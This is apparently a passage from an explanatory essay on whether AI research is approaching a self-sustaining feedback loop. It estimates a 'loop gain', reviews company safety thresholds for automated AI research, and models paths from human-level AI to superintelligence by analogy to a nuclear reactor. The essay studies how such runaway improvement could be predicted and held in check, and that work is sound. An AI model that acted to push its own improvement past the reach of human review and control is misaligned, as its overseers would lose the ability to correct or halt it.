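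When language models revise their own answers, the gains usually level off after a few rounds, and without outside feedback the answers often get worse. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models have only "quasi-introspection". The paper's review of current systems fits a simpler explanation equally well, that the models lack a reliable test of whether a revision helped. Even systems that rewrite their own code, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, depend on benchmarks that people supply.

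### No fixed level

In all these proposals, the threshold is a property of the AI. Burtsev argues that it is a property of the whole development process and need not lie at any particular level of capability. The loop gain also depends on how much of the AI's work survives testing and deployment and on how hard the remaining problems are, so two laboratories running the same model could be on opposite sides of the threshold.

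The threshold can also rise as a laboratory approaches it. In Burtsev's illustrative scenarios, capability runs from 0 today to 1 at the limit of current methods, and progress gets harder in proportion to 2/(1 − capability). The feedback needed to reach the threshold is therefore 2 at the start, 4 halfway along and 10 at a capability of 0.8. An AI just good enough to cross the threshold today would fall far short later, unless a new architecture provided more of the easier problems.

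In 2008, Yudkowsky described another way to cross the threshold without any new ability. He imagined an AI that improves itself so slowly that its next planned changes will take fifty years. It then rents or seizes thousands of times more computing power. Each improvement to its code now applies to far more hardware and leads to more subsequent improvements, much as each neutron in a larger pile has more uranium to pass through. In Burtsev's basic model, by contrast, extra computing power does not change the loop gain.

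Both can be right. If people and AI share the research, and AI can easily replace people, then adding computers increases the share of the work that benefits from better AI. This raises the loop gain, as in the last column of the coding table. If AI already does all the research, its share can't grow, so more computers only make everything happen sooner.

The practical weakness of Burtsev's view is that nobody can test a single model for a property of the whole laboratory. Also, over a year or two, a laboratory's procedures and the difficulty of its problems may change much less than its models do. The laboratory would then have a rough capability threshold for that period, even though no universal one exists.

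### The companies' own thresholds

AI companies need something they can test for, and three of them have written thresholds for a model's ability to do AI research into their safety policies. The table gives the 2025 versions, which specify what each company must do once a model reaches a threshold.

| Policy | Threshold | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | AI can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company | Stronger protection against theft of the model, and a written case that addresses the risk of it pursuing goals of its own |
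| Anthropic, May 2025 | AI brings about two years' worth of progress in one year, at the average pace of 2018–2024 | Still stronger protection against theft |
| OpenAI, April 2025 ("High") | AI helps as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security controls |
| OpenAI, April 2025 ("Critical") | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A halt to further development until adequate safeguards exist |
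| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Stronger security, and a safety review that also covers large-scale use inside the company |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | The same kind of review, with still stronger security |

Some of these thresholds are defined by a model's ability and others by the pace of research. The required ability ranges from that of the most junior researcher at Anthropic to that of any research team at Google, so the same model could cross one company's threshold long before another's. Testing ability can give warning before the model changes the pace of research. Measuring the pace accounts for bottlenecks, but it shows a change only after it has happened.

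Neither kind measures the loop gain. If feedback alone caused the faster pace, a lasting doubling would correspond to a loop gain of 0.5 and a lasting fivefold speed-up to 0.8, because the multiplier is 1/(1 − loop gain). A company could therefore pass the strictest of these limits on pace while its research was still subcritical. It could also be just above the threshold for some time before the pace changed enough for the policy to apply. Passing a limit while still subcritical is acceptable in a safety policy, because models that arrive five times as fast leave a fifth of the time to test each one, whether or not the process could sustain itself.

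## Whether AI research has passed the threshold

An estimate of a company's loop gain could show which side of the threshold it is on, which a limit on the pace of research can't. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues published figures that imply a rough estimate of about 0.6. At that value AI research would still be subcritical, though the feedback seems to be getting stronger. In their note on the paper, the two of them who work at METR call this calibration "very loose" and a first draft. Better evidence has appeared since, but most of it concerns how fast AI is improving, which is a poor guide to the loop gain.

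### The September 2026 estimate

The loop gain is the product of the return to research, the response of research effort to AI capability, and the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency. To estimate the return to research, Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a figure from a 2024 study of language models. They assume that research effort also triples, because staff numbers at the leading laboratories have grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. The return to research is the ratio of these two growth rates, ln 3 / ln 3, or 1.

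This leaves out the computing power that AI agents use for research, because no company had published a figure for it. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that coding agents' share of its research computing had grown a hundredfold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so this one must have started at 1% or less.

The paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI built to combine many benchmarks into one score. Across models, the score rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of e, or about 2.718. If multiplying algorithmic efficiency by some factor raises the score as much as multiplying compute by that factor, tripling efficiency adds 6.5 × ln 3, or about 7 points.

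Given these two values, the loop gain exceeds one if each extra point on the index raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive to reach that threshold.

No study has measured the effect of one point directly, so Cunningham and colleagues compare two dates. In February 2025 Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with its coding agent, and at that time studies had not clearly found that AI sped engineers up at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is ln 4 / 16, or about 9% per point, so

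loop gain = 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 ≈ 0.56

For a loop gain of one, the staff would have had to become nearly twelve times as productive over the same 16 points.

### How much AI speeds up researchers

The fourfold figure comes from a poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams in March 2026. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, and Cunningham and colleagues think four is very likely an overestimate. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence best guess that AI helped as much as having the staff work 1.55 times as fast. METR (2026) had already found an earlier survey in an Anthropic risk report to be weak evidence, partly because of its sample size and how it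 framed its questions.

Outside Anthropic, METR (2026) surveyed technical workers, whose median answers were that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and three times as fast. The speedup is larger because people also use AI for low-value tasks. Respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the value multiplier grew by about 3% per point, which gives a loop gain of 0.2. These workers may benefit less from AI than Anthropic's researchers do.

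Experiments can instead underestimate how much AI helps. In an experiment by METR (2026), 30% to 50% of software developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most, and its estimate is probably too low.

Even an accurate survey of researchers would overstate how much research effort increases, because research needs computing power for experiments as well as labour. If labour and computing power matter equally, quadrupling labour alone only doubles total effort, and the loop gain falls from 0.56 to 0.28. The calculation also mixes two models. Anthropic asked its staff about Mythos Preview, which is stronger than Opus 4.8, so the fourfold gain they reported corresponds to a rise of more than 16 points.

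### How the verdict depends on the inputs

Each row of the table changes one input and keeps the rest of the September calculation.

| Change | Loop gain |
|---|---|
| None | 0.56 |
| Efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, not threefold | 0.47 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 1.18 |
| Research effort doubles every year instead of tripling | 0.89 |
| AI doubles research effort instead of quadrupling it | 0.28 |
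| AI raises research effort by a factor of 1.55 | 0.18 |
| The whole fourfold gain came in the last 9 of the 16 points | 1.0 |

The tenfold figure is a 2026 estimate that covers every stage of building a model, whereas the threefold figure covers only pretraining, the long first stage. If the tenfold figure is right, the threshold drops to about 7% per point and AI research has already passed it.

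But tenfold growth in efficiency is hard to reconcile with the figure of 6.5. Together they imply that better algorithms alone add 15 points a year to the index, slightly more than the whole rise that Epoch AI measured. This would mean that training compute contributed nothing, although it has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If the 6.5 is reduced until algorithms and compute together add 14 points a year, the loop gain is 0.67. The same correction to the original calculation gives 0.47. This check is also rough, because estimates of training compute since 2024 are uncertain.

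Research effort is also hard to measure. Some of what counts as algorithmic progress comes from better data, and it is not known how much laboratories spend on data. If that spending has grown faster than other research spending, total effort has grown faster than the paper assumes, and the return to research is below one.

The last row of the table is harder to dismiss. The 9% is an average over more than a year, but the loop gain at any moment depends on what the latest point adds. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is probably increasing, because the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They conclude that feedback isn't yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but that it could be in the near future.

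A second way to estimate the effect of a point uses spending instead of a survey. A laboratory can get more research out of AI by running more copies of a model or by using a better one. Older research on this trade-off implies that one extra point on the index is worth about as much as 15% to 30% more copies. If the laboratory divides its budget well, 1% more copies raises total research effort by 1% times the share of research spending that goes on running them. For the loop gain to reach one, that share would have to be about half even at the top of the 15% to 30% range, and at the bottom the whole budget would not quite be enough. If the share were 10%, the loop gain would be between 0.1 and 0.2. The companies haven't published the actual share.

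### Evidence from inside a laboratory

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models have been improving nearly twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at the company with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute and staff numbers. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause this, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

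The result surprised some close observers. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

The estimate is fragile, though. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. The benchmarks consist of well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's models have nearly reached the top score on many of them. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to take the 80% largely on trust. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

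In the public version of an August document, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, which is a safety limit rather than a loop gain of one.

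Mowshowitz also quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year. But AI can do a good deal of the research without speeding it up much. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, one task after another, research would go only a third faster.

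Tests of AI models show where AI research still needs people. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's tests of public models on abilities that matter for AI research. In METR's original tests, the length of task that the best models could complete had doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The new tests add much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and the models were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

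The September calculation assumes that each point on the index represents the same gain in research ability. But a model that gains points by getting better at coding may be no better at deciding what to investigate.

### Repeating the estimate with newer figures

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more research labour a doubling of AI progress implies. If better algorithms and more training compute each used to supply half of all progress, and compute keeps its old pace, algorithms have to advance three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for a factor of two to three. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and if it matters as much as labour, a two- to threefold speed-up takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the estimate to about ten times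 as much labour.

Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold gain from the company's internal models, close to Cotra's figure. But it is unsettled how much researchers' productivity must rise for overall progress to double. METR (2026) guessed in a July note that they would need to be only about 3.5 times as productive.

The September calculation also required an almost exactly twelvefold gain for a loop gain of one, but over a rise of only 16 points. By October 2026 the models had improved further. If Anthropic's best model gained 14 points a year until October 2025 and 1.9 times that afterwards, it would have been about 36 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A twelvefold gain over 36 points is 7% per point, which gives a loop gain of 0.45. If the pace had stayed at 14 points a year throughout, the rise would have been 23 points and the loop gain 0.69. Both loop gains would be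 half as large if labour is only half of research effort.

The newer reports don't clearly show that the feedback is strengthening. Staff reported a fourfold gain in March and a twelvefold gain in October. The loop gain over those seven months was about 0.46 if the index rose at the faster pace, and about 0.87 if it rose at the slower pace. The September estimate of 0.56 lies between the two.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, reads the same evidence as moderate support for an intelligence explosion. He thinks a moderate rise in the index brought a large rise in research labour, which makes the link between them much stronger than he had believed. But the figures above show a large rise in the index. His view has changed less on whether a shortage of computing power for experiments will hold research back. Progress has doubled without hitting that limit, which rules out the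 most pessimistic views, but the limit could still appear later.

Davidson also argues that anyone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration should conclude that research effort produces more progress than expected, since something must explain the acceleration. His example is reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good results. But a new method can speed up progress for a year or two and then stop yielding gains, without any lasting change in the return to research.

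### Why fast progress doesn't settle the matter

In two imaginary laboratories, algorithmic efficiency triples and training compute grows 4.5-fold each year before AI starts to speed up research. The first laboratory has a loop gain of 0.56 and a hardening of 0.6, meaning that each 1% improvement makes further progress 0.6% slower. The second has a loop gain of 1.1 and a hardening of 0.2. It also gets less out of extra effort, so the return to research is one in both. The table shows the pace of overall progress compared with the pace before AI helped.

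| Time since AI began to help | Loop gain 0.56 | Loop gain 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
| 20 months | 1.8 times | 1.7 times |
| 3 years | 2.1 times | 3.2 times |
| 5 years | 2.3 times | 17 times |

In October 2026, twenty months after Anthropic launched its coding agent, the two laboratories would be nearly impossible to tell apart, and both would be within METR's confidence interval. The subcritical one would be slightly faster for the first year and a half. Burtsev writes that rapid growth is "neither necessary nor sufficient evidence" of criticality.

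A subcritical laboratory can look impressive partly because its compute is growing. More training compute makes models more capable, and more capable models do more research. Compute grows 4.5-fold a year, which adds about 10 points to the index annually. With 9% more research effort per point, that more than doubles research effort each year, even if algorithms don't improve. This doubling depends on an outside input, so it stops when compute stops growing. METR's finding that compute grew no faster than before doesn't rule out this effect, because steady growth in compute helps more once AI can do research.

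The amount of code is even weaker evidence. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but METR gives several reasons why this increase overstates the gain in research. AI may use more than twice as many lines for the same function. It also writes a lot of code that nobody would have bothered to write before, which is worth perhaps 5% to 20% as much as ordinary code.

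The share of code that AI writes is also a poor guide, because it can't exceed 100% however much research speeds up. At Anthropic it was already above 80% in May 2026. The loop gain depends on how much additional research the next improvement in AI makes possible, which could be very little even at a laboratory where AI writes all the code.

### What would measure the loop gain

The most direct test would randomly assign models of different strength to similar research teams, give each team the same computing budget, and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues include an experiment of this kind in the data they would most like to have. The models would need to be more than one point apart, since few experiments could distinguish a 9% gain from a 15% one. If they were five points apart, the teams with the stronger model would do about 1.5 times as much research as the others at 9%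 per point, and about 2.2 times as much at the threshold. The experiment would have to measure progress by something like the compute saved in training a model to a given level, because counting code or asking the researchers would have the same problems as before.

Such a trial would supply only one of the three factors. Estimating the return to research requires data on the training compute of models released since 2024, which would show how fast efficiency is growing, and on each laboratory's spending on people, experiments and AI agents. A laboratory could test whether experiments limit what extra labour can achieve by randomly giving some teams more labour and others more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI agents as the extra labour to save money, or simply asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or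 both.

Burtsev points out that the measurements would have to continue over several generations of models, because the feedback and the difficulty of further progress both change. In principle, a laboratory could measure their combined effect by giving one isolated group a better model early, then treating it the same as a comparable group. The loop gain would be above one if the first group's lead grew with each generation of AI the groups built, and below one if the lead shrank, however fast both groups were advancing.

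## How fast and how far growth would go after the threshold

A laboratory that measured a loop gain above one would still not know how fast its AI would improve or where the improvement would stop. A reactor is a poor guide to the speed of AI improvement because the two follow different growth curves.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

When k stays fixed above one, a reactor's power grows exponentially. Extra neutrons change neither k nor the generation time, so the power takes as long to go from one watt to two as from 1,000 watts to 2,000. In the standard equation for AI research, a loop gain above one makes the growth rate itself rise, so growth is hyperbolic. With the total elasticity of 1.15 from the earlier example, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes about 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes a year, the first ten take 6.5 years and the first twenty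 take 8.9. Infinitely many doublings fit into 10.1 years, at which point efficiency in the equation becomes infinite.

The equation leaves out the time an improvement takes to feed back into research, so in the equation the loop speeds up as progress does. In a nuclear chain reaction, by contrast, the time a neutron takes to reach the next nucleus doesn't depend on how many other neutrons there are.

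The further the loop gain is above one, the more steeply the growth rate rises. Tadepalli's baseline estimate of the returns to research is 1.07. It applies to the long run, when AI does most of the work, so it doesn't conflict with the figure of about 0.6 for today. At 1.07, doubling all the research done so far raises the growth rate by only about 5%. At 2.21, the top of the 95% range, it more than doubles the growth rate. The bottom of the range is 0.44, and 49% of 200,000 simulated combinations of the inputs come out above one. Tadepalli warns that this share is not the probability of an explosion, and the model doesn't account for any shortage of computing power for training or experiments.

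Other models give more dramatic results. In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. Forethought doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen in reality. The equations are meant to describe only part of the growth path, and some factor they leave out must keep growth from becoming infinite.

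### Rounds of improvement

They leave out the fact that improvements arrive in rounds. Researchers change a training method, train a model with it, and only then can the new model help with the next change. Forethought shows that growth to infinity is much harder to reach once a growth model includes these rounds.

Suppose an AI's capability, A, starts at 1 and grows by A² a year. If the feedback is continuous, A reaches infinity after exactly one year. If it comes in yearly rounds, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million after five years. Growth in yearly rounds is still far faster than exponential, but A is always finite.

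For A to reach infinity at a finite date, two conditions must hold. The rounds must shorten fast enough that infinitely many fit into a finite time, which Forethought calls the Zeno condition. Their total gains must also exceed any fixed limit, which it calls the boundlessness condition. Very large gains per round can't make up for rounds that shorten too slowly.

In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case that meets both conditions. In it, AI systems take over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI systems run on those computers, so they then work twice as fast, and the next doubling takes one year. Each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

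If the rounds instead last a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, about 12,000 of them fit into ten years. But infinitely many don't fit into any finite time, so A never reaches infinity, even if each round multiplies it by 2 to the power A. Shortening the nth round slightly, from 1/n to 1/n^1.01 years, satisfies the Zeno condition. A then reaches infinity even if the nth round adds only 1/n to it.

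These two cases also show how little the distinction can matter in practice. Starting from 1, the process that never reaches infinity produces a 620-digit number after four rounds, or about two years. The process that does reach infinity gains about two points in that time and takes roughly a century to reach infinity.

The Zeno condition fails whenever rounds have a minimum length. Forethought thinks they almost certainly do, though the minimum differs greatly between loops. Replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, and improving the main stage of training takes months. Within seconds, an AI can redesign its own scaffold, the software that lets it use tools and work in steps. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concentrates on software because a laboratory can put a better AI to work almost at once, while better hardware takes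 years of manufacturing and construction.

Progress can run at the pace of the short loops only if those loops can sustain growth on their own, as prompt neutrons do in a prompt critical reactor. Rewriting the scaffold around an unchanged model probably isn't enough, because the scaffold is a small part of what makes an AI good at research and improvements to it would soon run out.

Forethought finds the following path plausible. AI progress is exponential while people do the research. As AI takes over, each round of improvement gets shorter and the growth rate rises, until the rounds reach their minimum length. If each round still improves the AI by a fixed percentage, growth is then exponential again, but much faster. It slows as the AI approaches some ceiling. AI research would grow as a reactor does only in that fast exponential phase. Progress could be dangerously fast even without these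 changes in the shape of growth. If AI simply made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress.

### The limit set by delay

Burtsev reaches a similar conclusion by adding a fixed delay between an improvement and its effect on later research. With a reproduction number above one, the small lead that a laboratory gets from a lucky find keeps growing. As the pace of research rises without limit, the lead's growth rate approaches

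ln(reproduction number) / delay

This has the same form as the reactor's growth rate, ln k / τ. A very fast laboratory soon gets everything it can out of its current AI and must wait for the next one, so each delay multiplies the lead only by the reproduction number.

With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a delay of six months, the growth rate approaches a limit of ln 1.5 / 0.5, or about 0.81 a year. At that rate, the lead grows by a factor of 1.5 every six months and doubles about every ten months. The table shows how the laboratory approaches that limit if hardening is 0.6.

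| Yearly fall in the cost of research tasks | Time for the lead to double, no delay | Time for the lead to double, six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 37 months |
| 10-fold | 12 months | 23 months |
| 100-fold | 6 months | 17 months |
| Million-fold | 2 months | 13 months |
| No limit | Approaches zero | Approaches 10 months |

More money and researchers can speed up a laboratory's growth, but only up to the rate in the last row of the table. Faster growth would require a shorter delay. With a delay of one month, the shortest possible doubling time would be under two months.

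The formula describes small leads, not total progress, and measures them on a logarithmic scale, so when a lead doubles, the cost advantage is squared. If total progress followed the same pattern, efficiency would grow faster than exponentially but never become infinite, as Forethought expects when rounds have a minimum length.

### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Burtsev also simulates how long AI would take to go from human level to superintelligence. The model's scale runs from 0 today to 1 at the limit of current methods, with human-level AI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. Every scenario assumes a six-month delay and that the share of AI's gains that gets through testing and deployment rises from half towards all of them. The scenarios differ only in how strongly better AI raises research productivity.

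| Scenario | Highest reproduction number | Years to human-level AI | Years to superintelligence | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 24 | 96 | 72 |
| Weak feedback, always subcritical | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Briefly supercritical | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| Strong feedback | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| Strongest feedback | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Burtsev chose the 24 years to match surveys in which experts expected human-level AI around 2050, and no data yet establish how strong the feedback is or how fast progress gets harder. The positions of the two levels are also arbitrary, and moving superintelligence closer to the limit would lengthen every interval.

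The dates are less informative than the pattern, which is that feedback shortens the later part of the path most because its effects have had longer to build up. Even in the subcritical scenario, feedback brings superintelligence forward by 22 years, but human-level AI by less than three. In the briefly supercritical scenario, the reproduction number exceeds one only while capability is between about 0.11 and 0.30. This period ends well before human-level AI, but the head start lasts. With the strongest feedback, research stays supercritical until capability reaches about 0.87, so AI passes both human level and superintelligence in a single burst.

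All five scenarios have the same ceiling. Stronger feedback gets the AI there sooner but takes it no further.

### Growth spurts

An acceleration can also be a temporary growth spurt. Cunningham and colleagues think this is likely because AI will probably improve some parts of the training process much more than others. In the earlier example of a $100 million training run, AI can reduce only half of the cost. A 10% saving in that half cuts the total by 5% at first, but by less than 1% once that half has shrunk to $5 million.

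A growth spurt can also end because one part reaches its limit. A program that is already fairly efficient soon reaches its limit, but other algorithms have improved by factors of a hundred or more and may improve further.

Cunningham and colleagues report one experiment in which such a spurt seems to end. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that many volunteers have already optimised. Human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their gains nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars. The experiment tested only the effect of spending more on the same agent. A self-improvement loop would also replace the agent with a better one, which might find improvements its predecessor had missed. The agents' results also come from a single run.

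Better algorithms may also depend on larger training runs. There is evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster for large models (about 2.5-fold a year) than for small ones (1.5-fold). Cunningham and colleagues model an extreme version of this, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of compute and algorithmic quality. With 100 units of compute, raising algorithmic quality from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but further algorithmic improvements add nothing until the laboratory gets more chips.

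Researchers have also considered another explanation for the evidence, which is that laboratories looked for methods that suited large models because they had growing amounts of compute. An AI that had to improve itself on a fixed stock of chips might instead look for methods that suited small models, as university researchers do now.

### Computing power

A shortage of chips could end an acceleration even if ideas remained plentiful. Burtsev assumes that superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as human-level AI, and that the supply grows by about 28% a year. If the world has twice the computing power needed for human-level AI when that level is reached, it would take nearly 16 years to have enough for superintelligence, even in the scenario where software could make the jump in 0.45 years. If the supply instead grew at the recent rate for the world's stock of AI chips,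 about 3.3-fold a year, the wait would be a little over three years. The hundredfold requirement is only an assumption, and it already allows for better algorithms.

The supply of computing power may also grow more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Researchers also need chips earlier in the loop, to test ideas. Whether this need stops an explosion depends on how far extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how each company's mix of staff and research computing changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages.

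Whether more AI labour can make up for a fixed stock of chips depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing. If it is above one, a growing AI workforce can keep raising research effort. If it is below one, research effort approaches a limit. At 0.5, for example, with labour and computing equally important at the start, even unlimited labour would only double research effort.

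Whitfill and Wu got two conflicting estimates of the elasticity. It was 2.58 when they counted raw computing power, which means labour could easily replace computing power, but −0.10 when they counted the experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments. Computing became much cheaper over the decade, but the largest models grew so fast that an experiment near their size became more expensive.

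Whether an explosion is possible in their model depends on which estimate is used. In the earlier case, with β at 0.6 and λ at 0.8, AI does all the research and progress accelerates. That result holds if the elasticity is 2.58. If the elasticity is near zero and the number of experiments is fixed, progress slows instead, because it could accelerate only if past discoveries made new ones easier to find. If they did, human researchers alone could set off an explosion.

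Neither estimate is reliable. The data consist of 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent 90% of its research and development computing in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs. A constant error in the ratio would matter little, but if the ratio changed over the years, the estimate based on large experiments could be badly wrong.

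The result also depends on which experiments matter. If experiments on small models are informative enough, better algorithms ease the shortage by letting researchers run more of them with the same compute. If experiments must use models close in size to the best one, better algorithms don't increase the number researchers can run, because they improve the experimental models and the best model equally.

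### Limits on parallel work

Even with enough chips, a laboratory might not be able to use all its AI researchers at once. The standard equation accounts for some duplicated work but sets no upper limit on the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5 in it, a million times as many researchers always make progress a thousand times as fast.

Trammell (2026) finds this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements over several successive rounds. AI research also has steps that must happen in order. Some calculations in a training run need the results of earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at a time but don't make each run shorter. A million AI researchers would also have to combine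 their findings and avoid repeating one another's work.

Better tools can raise the number of researchers who can usefully work together. Trammell argues that the outcome depends on how fast these tools improve. If they keep pace with the number of AI researchers, the standard result holds. If they improve more slowly than the number of researchers grows, but faster than AI technology as a whole, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it.

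Nobody has measured which case applies. AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since copies can share code and notes without years of training, but Trammell expects this to bring a single large jump rather than a continuing rise. The argument applies only to progress from adding researchers. AI could also speed up research by becoming more intelligent, or by becoming more varied, so that a thousand copies no longer have the same blind spots.

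### Where growth would stop

In a power reactor, fission gradually uses up the uranium-235 and leaves behind fragments that absorb neutrons. Operators withdraw absorbers to keep k at one, but after a few years they have to replace the fuel. In a roughly similar way, AI research uses up the easier discoveries, and a new architecture can supply more, as new fuel does.

A bomb's chain reaction stops before most of its fuel has split. The energy it releases makes the core expand, more neutrons escape, and k falls below one within about a millionth of a second. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima split less than 2% of its uranium. Rapid AI research could also slow itself down. Burtsev notes that human review, room for experiments and secure places to run code may become bottlenecks as AI produces more, so a smaller share of its improvements would reach the next system. But a laboratory could clear its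 backlog and start again, which a bomb can't do because its core is destroyed.

A bomb that wastes 98% of its fuel can still destroy a city, which supports the reply in *If Anyone Builds It* that a limit need not be low. But the reply doesn't show that the limit for AI is high.

How high the ceiling is depends on which limit comes first. Forethought lists several, from the most that any intelligence could achieve down to the best that silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data allow. An intelligence explosion might stop at one of the lower limits, or earlier because of some weakness in the AI that started it, so two explosions could end at very different levels. The stop might be temporary. In Burtsev's model, a breakthrough that raises the ceiling also raises the reproduction number at once, so AI could improve in several bursts with slower periods between them.

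## Whether the threshold can be predicted and held

Rather than rely on a natural limit to stop the chain reaction, Fermi's group calculated in advance roughly how big the pile would be when it went critical, and had control rods ready to shut it down. Whether AI developers could do the same depends on how well they can measure the loop gain while it is still below one, and on what they could use to keep it there.

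### The inverse count

A subcritical pile multiplies its stray neutrons by 1/(1 − k), so the neutron count climbs more and more steeply as the pile grows. It is hard to judge by eye where such a curve will become vertical. Fermi's group therefore plotted the inverse of the count, which is proportional to 1 − k and falls to zero when k reaches one. Suppose a pile's source supplies 100 neutrons per generation and each new layer raises k by 0.02:

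| Layers added | k | Neutrons in the pile | 100 divided by the number of neutrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 1,000 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 1,250 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 1,667 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 2,500 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 5,000 | 0.02 |

After one new layer, the count has risen by only a quarter, but the last column has fallen from 0.10 to 0.08, which is enough to predict that the pile will go critical at the fifth layer.

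The method also works on the readings from Chicago Pile-1. The count was 4,400 at layer 51 and 12,400 at layer 54, and a straight line through the inverses reaches zero at about layer 55.7. The finished pile had 57 layers. Early readings are less reliable. A line through the inverses at layers 15 and 51 reaches zero too soon, at layer 51.3, because each later layer raises k by less. Fermi's group partly corrected for this by dividing the square of the pile's effective radius by the count, which gave a straighter line. The error was on the safe side, since builders who trusted the early line would have taken precautions earlier than necessary.

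### An AI version of the plot

The multiplier for AI research has the same form, so the old pace of progress divided by the new one equals 1 − loop gain. For example, if AI has made progress 1.25 times as fast, the loop gain is 0.2. A laboratory could plot this ratio every few months and extrapolate the trend.

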